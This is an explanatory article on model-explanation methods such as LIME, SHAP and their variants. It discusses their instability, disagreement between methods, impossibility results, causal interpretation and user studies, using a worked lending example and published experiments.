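Shrestha and colleagues compared LIME, LEMON and HF-LIME on five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths. They report that HF-LIME reduced the error by 64.8% on average compared with LIME and by 32% compared with LEMON. In their results, HF-LIME had the lowest error in 83 of the 90 settings, tied with LEMON in five and did worse than LEMON in two, both with neural networks. They nevertheless write that it had the lowest error in every setting.

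Most of the improvement seems to come from better sampling. At LIME's default width, the root mean squared error in probability, averaged over all datasets and models, was 0.42 for LIME, 0.17 for LEMON and 0.15 for HF-LIME. LEMON still fits a straight line, so better sampling accounts for about 90% of the reduction and HF-LIME's more flexible surrogate for the rest. For neural networks, HF-LIME's average error at this width was still 0.24, too large to predict reliably which way a decision would go.

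The comparison at wide kernels is also unfair to LIME. The test points came from the same distribution as the copies that LEMON and HF-LIME learned from, whereas LIME samples from the whole range of the data and then applies weights. With 32 features, as in the breast cancer data, the default kernel width is 4.2. If the features are standardised, a typical test point is unlike any real patient because it differs from the patient being explained by about four standard deviations in every feature.

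Even a very low error on such a test may not mean that an explanation is useful. For a naive Bayes model on these data, LIME's error was 0.513, while LEMON and HF-LIME both had an error of 0.001. A straight line can match a probability that closely over such a large region only if the probability hardly changes there. The low error would then mean that the model gives nearly the same answer for all these implausible patients, which doesn't help explain its answer for a real one.

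The results for narrow kernels are more convincing. At a width of 0.1, the average error was 0.066 for LIME, 0.030 for LEMON and 0.017 for HF-LIME. At this width the test points are close to the case, and LIME has almost no nearby copies to learn from.

All these figures measure the surrogate's predictions, not the weights that a reader sees. HF-LIME calculates a feature's weight by adding up the coefficients of all the terms that contain it, including any that are 0 for the case being explained. For example, if a term applied only to amounts above 0.9, its coefficient would still count in the explanation for someone whose amount was 0.8. Shrestha and colleagues did not test whether the weights were right.

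A more flexible surrogate also cannot detect an effect that is absent from the copies it is fitted to. With a narrow kernel, HF-LIME could reproduce the applicant's 4.16 and every nearby prediction and still give the collateral no weight.

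## Why can one decision receive different explanations?

The explanation of the applicant's approval can change even when the model, the applicant and the decision stay the same. LIME draws new randomly altered copies of the application on each run, and an analyst may choose different settings, correct a minor detail of the application or switch to another method. Drawing more copies removes only the variation caused by random sampling.

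### Random copies

The applicant's weights of 0.40 for amount, 0.40 for security and 0.20 for tenure are those LIME would give with an unlimited number of copies. With the default 5,000, each weight varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Tenure would outrank amount in about one run in ten. In one run in 40, tenure's weight would be negative, as if being a long-standing customer had counted against the applicant.

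This noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies. With 20,000 copies it would halve, and tenure would outrank amount in only about one run in 200. But amount and security would still be equally likely to rank above each other, however many copies were used, because their true weights are equal.

Trained models have the same problem. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 copies and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every explanation. They also explained a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which gives LIME 600 features to choose from. Two runs agreed on the top feature 37% of the time for one patient and 31% of the time for another.

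Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found much less noise with 5,000 copies and only 12 features. For 120 people in the US census data, the rankings from two runs typically had a correlation of 0.94, and the top three features were usually the same.

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's weights for an image settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their proof requires a number of copies that rises with the seventh power of the number of patches, so doubling the patches multiplies it by 128. Far fewer copies are probably enough, so the proof is of little use for choosing a number. Running LIME several times and comparing the results is more practical.

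### Settings and sampling

Using more copies cannot remove differences caused by the settings, because the weights converge to different values for each setting. The choice of bins or kernel width can make a weight become zero or change sign, as the lending example showed.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that changing the kernel width alone can turn LIME into either of two other methods. With a very wide kernel, LIME gives the Banzhaf value, which is the effect of adding a feature, averaged over every combination of the others. With a very narrow kernel, it gives the effect of removing only that feature. For the applicant whose high income and high savings are each enough for approval, the Banzhaf value is 0.5 for both features, and the effect of removing either one is 0. LIME would therefore credit both features if the kernel were very wide and neither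 if it were very narrow.

The explanation also depends on how the copies are drawn. The last section's comparison of LIME's copies with real records came from a larger experiment, in which Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the census data. The forest used six features: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship.

For each person, Burger drew 1,500 records from the 150 most similar people in the training data and fitted LIME's linear surrogate to them to produce the reference explanation. Burger then replaced the records in five ways and refitted the surrogate. Shuffling a column keeps all its values but breaks its relationship with the other columns. The table again shows errors for the 50 most similar people not used for training.

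| Source of the copies | Top feature differs from the reference | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.0064 |
| Second draw of the same kind | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

The 8.0% is ordinary sampling noise, which more records would reduce. Shuffling changed the top feature about twice as often but had almost no effect on the error, so an analyst who checked only the error would have no reason to prefer either explanation. At the person's own values, the shuffled versions were slightly closer to the forest than the reference was, with average errors of 0.034 and 0.043 respectively.

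Equally accurate surrogates can therefore give different main reasons for the same prediction. Overlapping features are one likely cause. Nearly everyone recorded as a husband is also recorded as married, so surrogates can weight the two features differently and still give similar outputs for real people. Burger's percentages measure only how much the explanations differ from a reference explanation, which may not be correct itself.

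The 90.0% for LIME's own sampler is harder to interpret because the sampler's copies differ from the real records in several ways at once. Burger cautions that the comparison is not a test of LIME in general.

### Small changes to the case

LIME's default bins can make an explanation change abruptly when a feature's value crosses the edge of a bin. Suppose the applicant asks for a loan of 0.49 instead of 0.51. The lender's formula gives 2.61 instead of 2.71, and the reasons for the approval are the same. But the amount is now in a lower bin, so the weights for amount and security fall from 0.40 to 0.13, while tenure stays at 0.20 and becomes the top feature. Using more copies would only make this change more certain.

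Explanations for similar cases should sometimes differ sharply. If security fell from 0.01 to −0.01, the lender would refuse the loan, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) measures variation between similar cases separately from noise between runs. Its measure, regularity, is the similarity between a case's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours in the data. A low score could come from erratic explanations or from an erratic model.

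In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a little noise to each of 100 cases and compared LIME's top five features before and after. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The index averaged 0.88 over six datasets and three kinds of neural network, ranging from 0.31 for one network that classified land by forest cover to 1.00 for several others.

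### What SHAP calculates

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley values described earlier. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals a case's features one at a time, and averages each feature's effect on the prediction over every possible order.

In the original lending example, the average prediction is 0. Revealing tenure adds 0.16 in any order. Revealing the amount before the security adds nothing, because good and weak collateral are equally likely and their effects cancel, but revealing it afterwards adds 4. The same is true of security, so averaging over the two orders gives amount and security 2 each, and the three contributions add up to 4.16.

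Ten features already have 3.6 million possible orders, so a program needs a shortcut. KernelSHAP fits a linear surrogate to copies with some features present and others replaced, as LIME does, but without the penalty and with different weights. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, give the weight of a copy that keeps k of the case's d features:

weight = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With ten features, a copy that keeps nine has a weight of 0.1, and so does a copy that keeps only one. A copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.001. Of these, LIME's kernel would give the most weight to the copy that keeps nine. For copies that keep all the features or none, the formula divides by zero. This amounts to an infinite weight, so the surrogate must match both the prediction and the average exactly.

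For a linear model with replacement values drawn independently, the order in which features are revealed makes no difference. Each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For a customer with a tenure of −0.8, tenure would contribute 0.2 × (−0.8 − 0) = −0.16. LIME without bins would give the coefficient, 0.2. Both numbers are right despite their opposite signs, because this customer's tenure is below average but a longer one would help.

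The same approval can therefore have several explanations, even without any sampling noise:

| Explanation | Tenure | Amount | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default settings | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| LIME, kernel width 0.25, no penalty | 0.20 | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| LIME without bins, very small neighbourhood | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.16 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

KernelSHAP also has sampling noise, unless there are few enough features to try every combination. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds a way to detect when the estimates have converged and to calculate confidence intervals for them. In Patel's comparison, LIME's weight for age varied about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's, after adjusting for their different scales. But KernelSHAP queried the model about 60,000 times per explanation, while LIME queried it 5,000 times. By the square-root rule, that difference alone could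 account for a factor of about 3.5.

Patel mainly studied the effect of rounding a feature before it reaches the model. Replacing each person's age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins, changed at most 5.8% of the predicted classes. The change in KernelSHAP's contribution for age was always larger than its own noise, by a factor of 2.4 to 59. The change in LIME's weight for age exceeded its noise only with three bins. With five or ten, it was no larger than the typical difference between two runs on the original data, so someone who compared one run before rounding with one run after could easily have mistaken noise for an effect.

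### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other.

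Nearly all of them said the sizes of the numbers were not comparable between methods, so Krishna and colleagues measured other kinds of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Two other measures compare how the explanations order any features the user selects, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order.

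One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on a model's gradients. It ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference, or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement between the methods.

- For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants.
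- For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Random orderings of a typical 44-word text would score about 0.02.
- For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82.

High feature agreement on the COMPAS data is weak evidence that two explanations agree, because two random lists of five of the seven features would share 71% of their entries on average. Disagreement was generally greater on a German credit dataset with 20 features. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or greater than disagreement for logistic regression.

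In a separate study, participants saw pairs of explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar pattern for credit risk, based on feature rankings across many applicants. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, which could be due to chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. A bank that gave customers only the main reason would give a different reason depending on which method it used.

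Two explanations can disagree even if neither is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and treat missing features in the same way. For example, the two explanations of the bankruptcy might disagree because one method explained the probability of denial and the other the probability of approval. If the methods match on all three points and still disagree, noise or a poor fit becomes a more likely cause.

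*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This could make a new model easier to explain, but it cannot help someone already refused by an existing model. Methods that share a flaw could also agree on a wrong explanation.

### More stable versions of LIME

Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME deals only with sampling noise. Each time LIME selects a feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably lead again with new copies. If the test fails, S-LIME estimates how many copies it needs, draws them and starts again. For the first sepsis patient, agreement on the top feature rose from 37% to 100%, with up to 100,000 copies. The limit is necessary because the test might never pass when two features are equally important, as amount and security are in the lending example.

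GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, changes where the copies are placed. They argue that LIME wastes most of its copies when the kernel is narrow. With 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, a copy that lacks just one patch has a weight of about one ten-millionth. The penalty then dominates, as it did with the narrow kernel in the lending example, and the order of the surrogate's weights is mostly noise. This result depends on the distance measure, however. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* gives a formula for the popular LIME software under which even a copy that lacks half its patches has a weight of 0.71.

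Like HF-LIME, GLIME draws copies close to the case more often instead of giving them more weight. One version, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same explanation as LIME. Another adds random noise around the case, which makes the explanation more local as well as more stable. In tests on 100 images, the top 20 patches from two runs of LIME had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with over 2,000 copies, while both versions of GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400.

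That result may be less impressive than it looks for GLIME-Binomial. Under Tan and colleagues' formula, the method removes a given patch from only about one copy in nine million at a width of 0.25. If the experiment followed the formula, nearly all of the 400 copies were identical to the original image. A surrogate fitted to them would give every patch the same weight on every run, so the explanation would be stable but contain no information about the prediction.

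Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace the straight line with a neural decision tree. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the copies, make its yes-or-no splits gradual, and adjust them to match the model more closely. They report consistently better fidelity than with the usual surrogates. Their stability score compares only the relative sizes of the weights, so two explanations would count as identical even if every weight in one were ten times as large.

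Like LS-LIME, Khadka and colleagues' ABLE samples around the nearest point where the model's decision changes. It starts from points close to the case, moves each one until the decision flips, and then moves it back until the decision reverts. It then fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs to get the weights. For the lending applicant, nearly all the weight would go to security.

The four versions of ABLE had average Jaccard indexes of 0.90 to 0.93 under small changes to the case, compared with 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for GLIME. Three of the four need the model's gradients, so they are not model-agnostic. The fourth only needs to query the model and scored 0.901, slightly below GLIME's 0.903. The gap between ABLE and LIME was much larger in fidelity, with an average R² of 0.83 to 0.91 for ABLE and 0.50 for LIME. But Khadka and colleagues tested each method in its own neighbourhood,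 and a small neighbourhood is usually easier to fit.

### Stable but wrong

A stable explanation can still be wrong. The easiest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix the seed of its random number generator, so that it draws the same copies every time. If that seed led LIME to rank tenure above amount for the lending applicant, every later run would repeat the error, and nobody would see the variation that might have warned them. With a very wide kernel and enough copies, LIME would make the same error with any seed.

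One of Khadka and colleagues' networks predicted credit card defaults. For this network, LIME selected the same top five features before and after every small change (a Jaccard index of 1.000), but the surrogate's average R² was 0.385, so on average it left more than 60% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained.

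## What may a reader conclude from the weights?

Two applicants can have the same weights, stable and correctly calculated, and still need opposite advice. SHAP gives the lending applicant 0.16 for tenure, 2 for amount and 2 for security. A second applicant has the same tenure, a small loan (−0.8) and weak collateral (−0.3). The lender's formula again predicts 0.16 + 4 = 4.16, and SHAP gives the same three weights. But a slightly larger loan would raise the first applicant's prediction at a rate of 5 per unit and lower the second's at the same rate.

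A careful reader might notice that the second applicant's loan is smaller than average and guess that this helped. The guess is correct in this case, but the same reasoning isn't reliable in general.

### Would raising the feature raise the score?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large group of methods cannot reliably answer this question. The proof applies to methods with two properties:

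- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's contribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the case, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change from the baseline.

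For a model with only one feature, completeness already determines the contribution:

contribution = output for this case − average output

This formula does not include the model's slope at the case. The table shows four models that use only the loan amount, with all amounts from −1 to 1 equally likely. Each model's output follows straight lines between the points shown, and the applicant asks for 0.8.

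| Model | Output at −1 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 1 | Average | Contribution | Effect of a slightly larger loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 | Rises by 5 per unit |
| B | −7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Falls by 5 per unit |
| C | −6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | None |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Rises by 5 per unit |

The loan amount has the same contribution in models A, B and C, but a larger loan changes the output differently in each. Models A and D are identical for every loan above 0.6, yet the contribution is 4 in one and 0 in the other. The contributions differ because the two models have different outputs for small loans, which affect the average even though this applicant did not ask for one.

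The proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour near the case and any value of the contribution, one can build a model that has both by adjusting its outputs far from the case. A model that rises near the case can therefore have the same contribution as one that falls there, and a reader who sees only that number cannot tell them apart.

To state the result exactly, suppose a reader has to decide between two possible behaviours near the case, such as rising and falling. Call the reader's chance of being right about a rising model the specificity, and the chance of being right about a falling model the sensitivity, taking the worst case among all such models each time. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for interpreting its output:

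specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously beyond the neighbourhood in question and that some of the baseline data lie there. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the case with straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not. If the applicant knew that the lender's model was linear, they could find the exact slope by dividing a feature's SHAP contribution by the feature's distance from its average.

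The guarantee concerns the worst case, so it does not show that most SHAP explanations mislead people. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average for a very simple family of models, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve. For baselines that meet certain conditions, the contribution and the slope at *x* = 1 have different signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, *x*² − *x* is rising at *x* = 1, but its contribution there is negative if the baseline values average 0.

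### Tests on eight datasets

Real training might produce models that are easier to interpret than the theorem implies. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. They explained 20 cases per network. They moved the value of each feature they examined up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's outputs. They then checked whether the explanations predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

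SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On the tables, LIME and two gradient-based methods did much better, but not reliably. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The test of direction was harsher on SHAP than necessary. It treated a large positive contribution as a sign that raising the feature would help, whether the feature was above or below its average. With that rule, SHAP could do no better than chance even on a linear model, because a helpful feature has a negative contribution for anyone below average. A better rule might have improved the results for the simpler networks, but it would not affect the theorem, which covers every rule.

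The theorem does not cover LIME because LIME is not complete, as the gap between the surrogate's score and the applicant's 4.16 showed. If the kernel width is fixed, LIME's default version for tables does satisfy the linearity condition, apart from sampling noise and the small ridge penalty.

LIME's weights can still mislead someone who acts on them. The tests used a version that added a little noise around each case and did not group values into bins, so its better results do not carry over to the default version. In the lending example, a narrow neighbourhood could miss the effect of losing the collateral, and a wide one could give the wrong sign for the effect of a small change in the loan.

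### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model to answer it. If the applicant wants to know whether a slightly larger loan would help, two queries are enough. The lender's prediction is 4.16 at 0.8 and 4.66 at 0.9. An ICE curve answers the same kind of question for a whole range of amounts.

Checking whether a model responds to a feature at all takes more queries, because a response could lie between the tested values. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for models whose output changes by at most L per unit. Suppose we want to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ of the case. With n random queries, the chance of finding it is:

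1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries find the change 92% of the time. The test gives no false positives. For ten features that can change together, the chance per query falls to about 0.01%, and a success rate of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct querying therefore takes far more queries for a vague question, such as "does anything here matter?", than for a specific one.

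The guarantee does not strictly cover the lender's formula, whose output jumps when security reaches 0. But the jump would be easy to find, because a random value of security has an even chance of being below 0.

### Does a weight of zero mean the feature does not matter?

Model D shows that a feature can have a SHAP contribution of 0 even when the model responds strongly to it. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

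The theorem alone does not refute that conclusion, because it requires a feature with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The conclusion is still unsafe, because a criterion that helps in combination with some criteria and harms in combination with others can have a Shapley value of zero. Running the analysis with and without the criterion would test the conclusion directly.

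A LIME weight of zero is no more reliable, because a feature that the model uses can get a weight of zero when the number of bins increases from four to five.

A weight that is clearly different from zero is better evidence that the model uses a feature, at least when the method samples features independently. It does not show that the feature helps predict the outcome. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 noise features unrelated to the outcome. The model learned chance patterns in its small training set, and SHAP correctly gave weight to the features it had used. Shuffling those features in new data did not make the predictions worse, because the features had not been improving them.

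### An effect in the model and an effect in the world

A feature can also improve predictions without being related to the outcome. Suppose repayment depends only on an applicant's regular pay, which the lender doesn't record. The lender does record total deposits, which are regular pay plus one-off transfers, and the transfers themselves. Transfers have nothing to do with pay, so they do not predict repayment. But the best model is:

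prediction = deposits − transfers

The model uses transfers only to remove an irrelevant part of the deposits. Subtracting them recovers regular pay exactly. People who receive transfers are no better or worse as borrowers than anyone else, but the PDP for transfers falls by 1 per unit, so a reader might wrongly conclude that they are worse.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for the output of many explanation methods on an abstract version of this example. Most of the methods, including PDPs, gave importance to the suppressor when the noise in the two features was correlated. An earlier simulation, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same problem with SHAP and Anchors. It concluded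 that some interpretations of LIME's weights suggested by Ribeiro and colleagues are unjustified, because LIME cannot rule out suppressors, but acknowledged that nobody knows how often suppressors affect explanations in practice.

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that definition, the weight for transfers is an error. The weight correctly describes the model, since removing transfers would make the predictions worse, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about borrowers.

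The weight is also a poor guide to what an applicant should do. An applicant who turned down a transfer of 1 would also have 1 less in deposits, so the prediction would not change. The PDP shows how the prediction changes when transfers fall and deposits stay the same, which would require regular pay to rise.

### The patients with asthma

A model of deaths from pneumonia shows how dangerous this mistake could be. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that aimed to send low-risk patients home and admit high-risk patients to hospital. One of the systems learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

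The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send them home would have taken away the care that had kept them alive.

A faithful explanation would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Even the causal statement "asthma led to better survival" could have been true under the hospitals' existing policy, because asthma led to intensive care. But the doctors needed to know what would happen to patients with asthma without that care.

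Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, in 86% of comparisons between a patient who died and one who survived, they ranked the patient who died higher, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew several ways to correct the networks' treatment of asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps involving pregnant women. In the logistic regression, they could change the weight for asthma.

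Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the records of 9,847 patients and found the asthma pattern again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An explanation can be very useful for raising such suspicions, but confirming them requires knowing how hospitals treat patients.

### When a partial dependence plot can show a cause

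Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for a PDP is the same as a standard formula for causal effects, the back-door adjustment:

E[outcome if we set the feature to x] = average over the other features of E[outcome | feature = x, other features]

A PDP averages the model's predictions in just this way. If the model predicts the expected outcome correctly, the PDP shows the average causal effect, provided the other features meet two conditions:

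- The feature of interest does not cause any of them, directly or indirectly.
- Together they block every back-door path, a route by which something else, such as a common cause, could link the feature to the outcome.

The transfers fail the first condition because they increase deposits. The second condition fails if an important common cause is missing from the data. Adding every available feature does not always solve this, because holding constant a feature that two factors both influence can create a misleading link between those factors.

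Zhao and Hastie illustrate the conditions with house prices in the Boston area. They assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the size of homes. Under that assumption, and if no common cause is missing, the PDP suggests that pollution has little effect on prices until it reaches a fairly high level, at which point prices drop sharply. They say the drop needs further investigation, since an unrecorded factor could explain it.

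Distance from the city's employment centres gives a different result. Prices are generally higher further out, but the ICE curves fall with distance, with most of the drop very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that living further out brings other advantages, such as less crime, which raise prices. The ICE curves hold those advantages fixed and so show only the direct effect of distance. A family deciding where to buy would probably care about the total effect, which has the opposite sign.

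Even when both conditions hold, an ICE curve does not show what would happen to a particular person. The model predicts an average outcome for people with the same recorded features, and those people may respond differently from one another. Zhao and Hastie recommend using the plots to generate hypotheses, which a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study can then test.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) extends the PDP to total effects on the model's output. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, changes one feature, lets the features it influences change too, and then queries the black box. For transfers, the total dependence plot would be flat, because deposits rise by the same amount. The paper proves that an ordinary PDP shows only the direct effect on the output, with everything else held at its original value.

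These plots are reliable only to the extent that the causal model behind them is accurate. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* criticises existing causal methods for assuming that no unmeasured factor affects both the features and the predictions, and for often explaining single pixels when people need to know about recognisable features of an image. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that many goals of explanation require knowledge of causal roles that current attribution methods cannot provide.

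### Does a zero weight for race mean the model treats groups alike?

Suppose the lender's model does not use ethnicity but adds 1 point to its prediction for anyone living in the north of a city, where 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live. LIME and SHAP with independent sampling would give ethnicity a weight of 0, and its PDP would be flat. These results would be correct, since changing only the recorded ethnicity would not change any prediction. But the first group would score 0.6 points higher on average, because the district is a proxy for ethnicity.

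A total dependence plot could show the 0.6 points if its causal model allowed ethnicity to influence where people live. SHAP with conditional sampling could also give ethnicity some weight, although the model being explained does not use it.

A weight for ethnicity does not prove that a model is unfair. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use an attribute only to remove its influence from other features. If a biased exam marked one group 5 points too low, a model that added those points back would give weight to group membership while treating equally able people alike.

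Correlated features also make feature rankings unreliable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are so similar that equally good models can rely on either one, no ranking can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. For example, a lender's model might rely mainly on income after one training run and on the debt-to-income ratio after the next. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

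Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP is unreliable for finding stand-ins for protected traits when features are strongly correlated. This is a serious problem for audits that rely on rankings, because a lender could retrain its model until the suspicious feature moved down the list. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. However, the average describes the whole set of models, while an applicant wants to know about the one that made the decision.

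An auditor who knows applicants' ethnicity can compare the groups' predictions directly instead of relying on the weights, which would reveal the difference of 0.6 points. To find out whether the district causes the difference, the auditor can set it to the same value for everyone and query the model again. If the difference disappears, the model was producing it through the district.

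## Do these explanations help people judge individual decisions?

Most people who receive an explanation cannot query the model to check it. A loan officer might see only a prediction and a short list of weights, and must decide whether to follow the prediction. Different experiments have tested whether such lists lead people to understand the model better, trust it more, or make better decisions. An explanation could have one of these effects without the others.

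### The first experiments with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs had snow in the background and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

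At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

Another experiment used two classifiers that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had learned to rely on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", and scored 94.0% on test messages from the same groups but only 57.3% on new web pages about the two subjects. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the test messages and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone who chose by test score would have picked the classifier that did worse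 on the web pages.

Crowd workers saw explanations of both classifiers for six documents, with up to six words in each explanation. Most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages. They also did well with explanations from the simpler procedure that removes one word at a time, but LIME's explanations worked better. In another experiment, crowd workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Three rounds of this took under 11 minutes in total and made the classifier much better at sorting the new pages.

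These are real successes, but the tasks involved finding faults in a model, and common sense was enough to recognize the faults once LIME had highlighted them, as with the snow that isn't part of a wolf. A loan officer who reads that tenure, amount and security led to an approval has no such clue, because a lender could sensibly consider all three.

### Predicting the model's output

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict what it will do next. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this with 32 undergraduates, some of whom took part twice. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and people in US census data as earning more or less than $50,000.

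In one version of the test, the students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. In the other version, they saw a case with the model's prediction and had to say what the model would predict after a few words or features changed, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, which meant students could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

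LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. On the reviews it raised accuracy by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The census result is encouraging but not conclusive, because Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data and only this one of the ten results was statistically significant. If none of the methods worked, ten independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time.

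One of the reviews shows how LIME can fail. The model rated it positive, but rated it negative after three words were changed. LIME had listed all three words, each with a weight below 0.04, and gave an intercept of 0.91. A student who added the weights correctly would have expected the score to fall by less than 0.12 and the review to stay positive.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods on both kinds of data, even though it had made no measurable difference on the reviews. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct answers, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps people.

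### Exact explanations and overlooked mistakes

Better fidelity would have prevented the error about the film review, but it would not solve every problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, which explain its predictions completely and exactly, while others saw only the predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

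People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw none, apparently because too much detail confused them.

Understanding the model did not help participants use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have benefited from following it closely. But those who understood it best followed it no more closely than those who were shown an eight-feature model as a black box.

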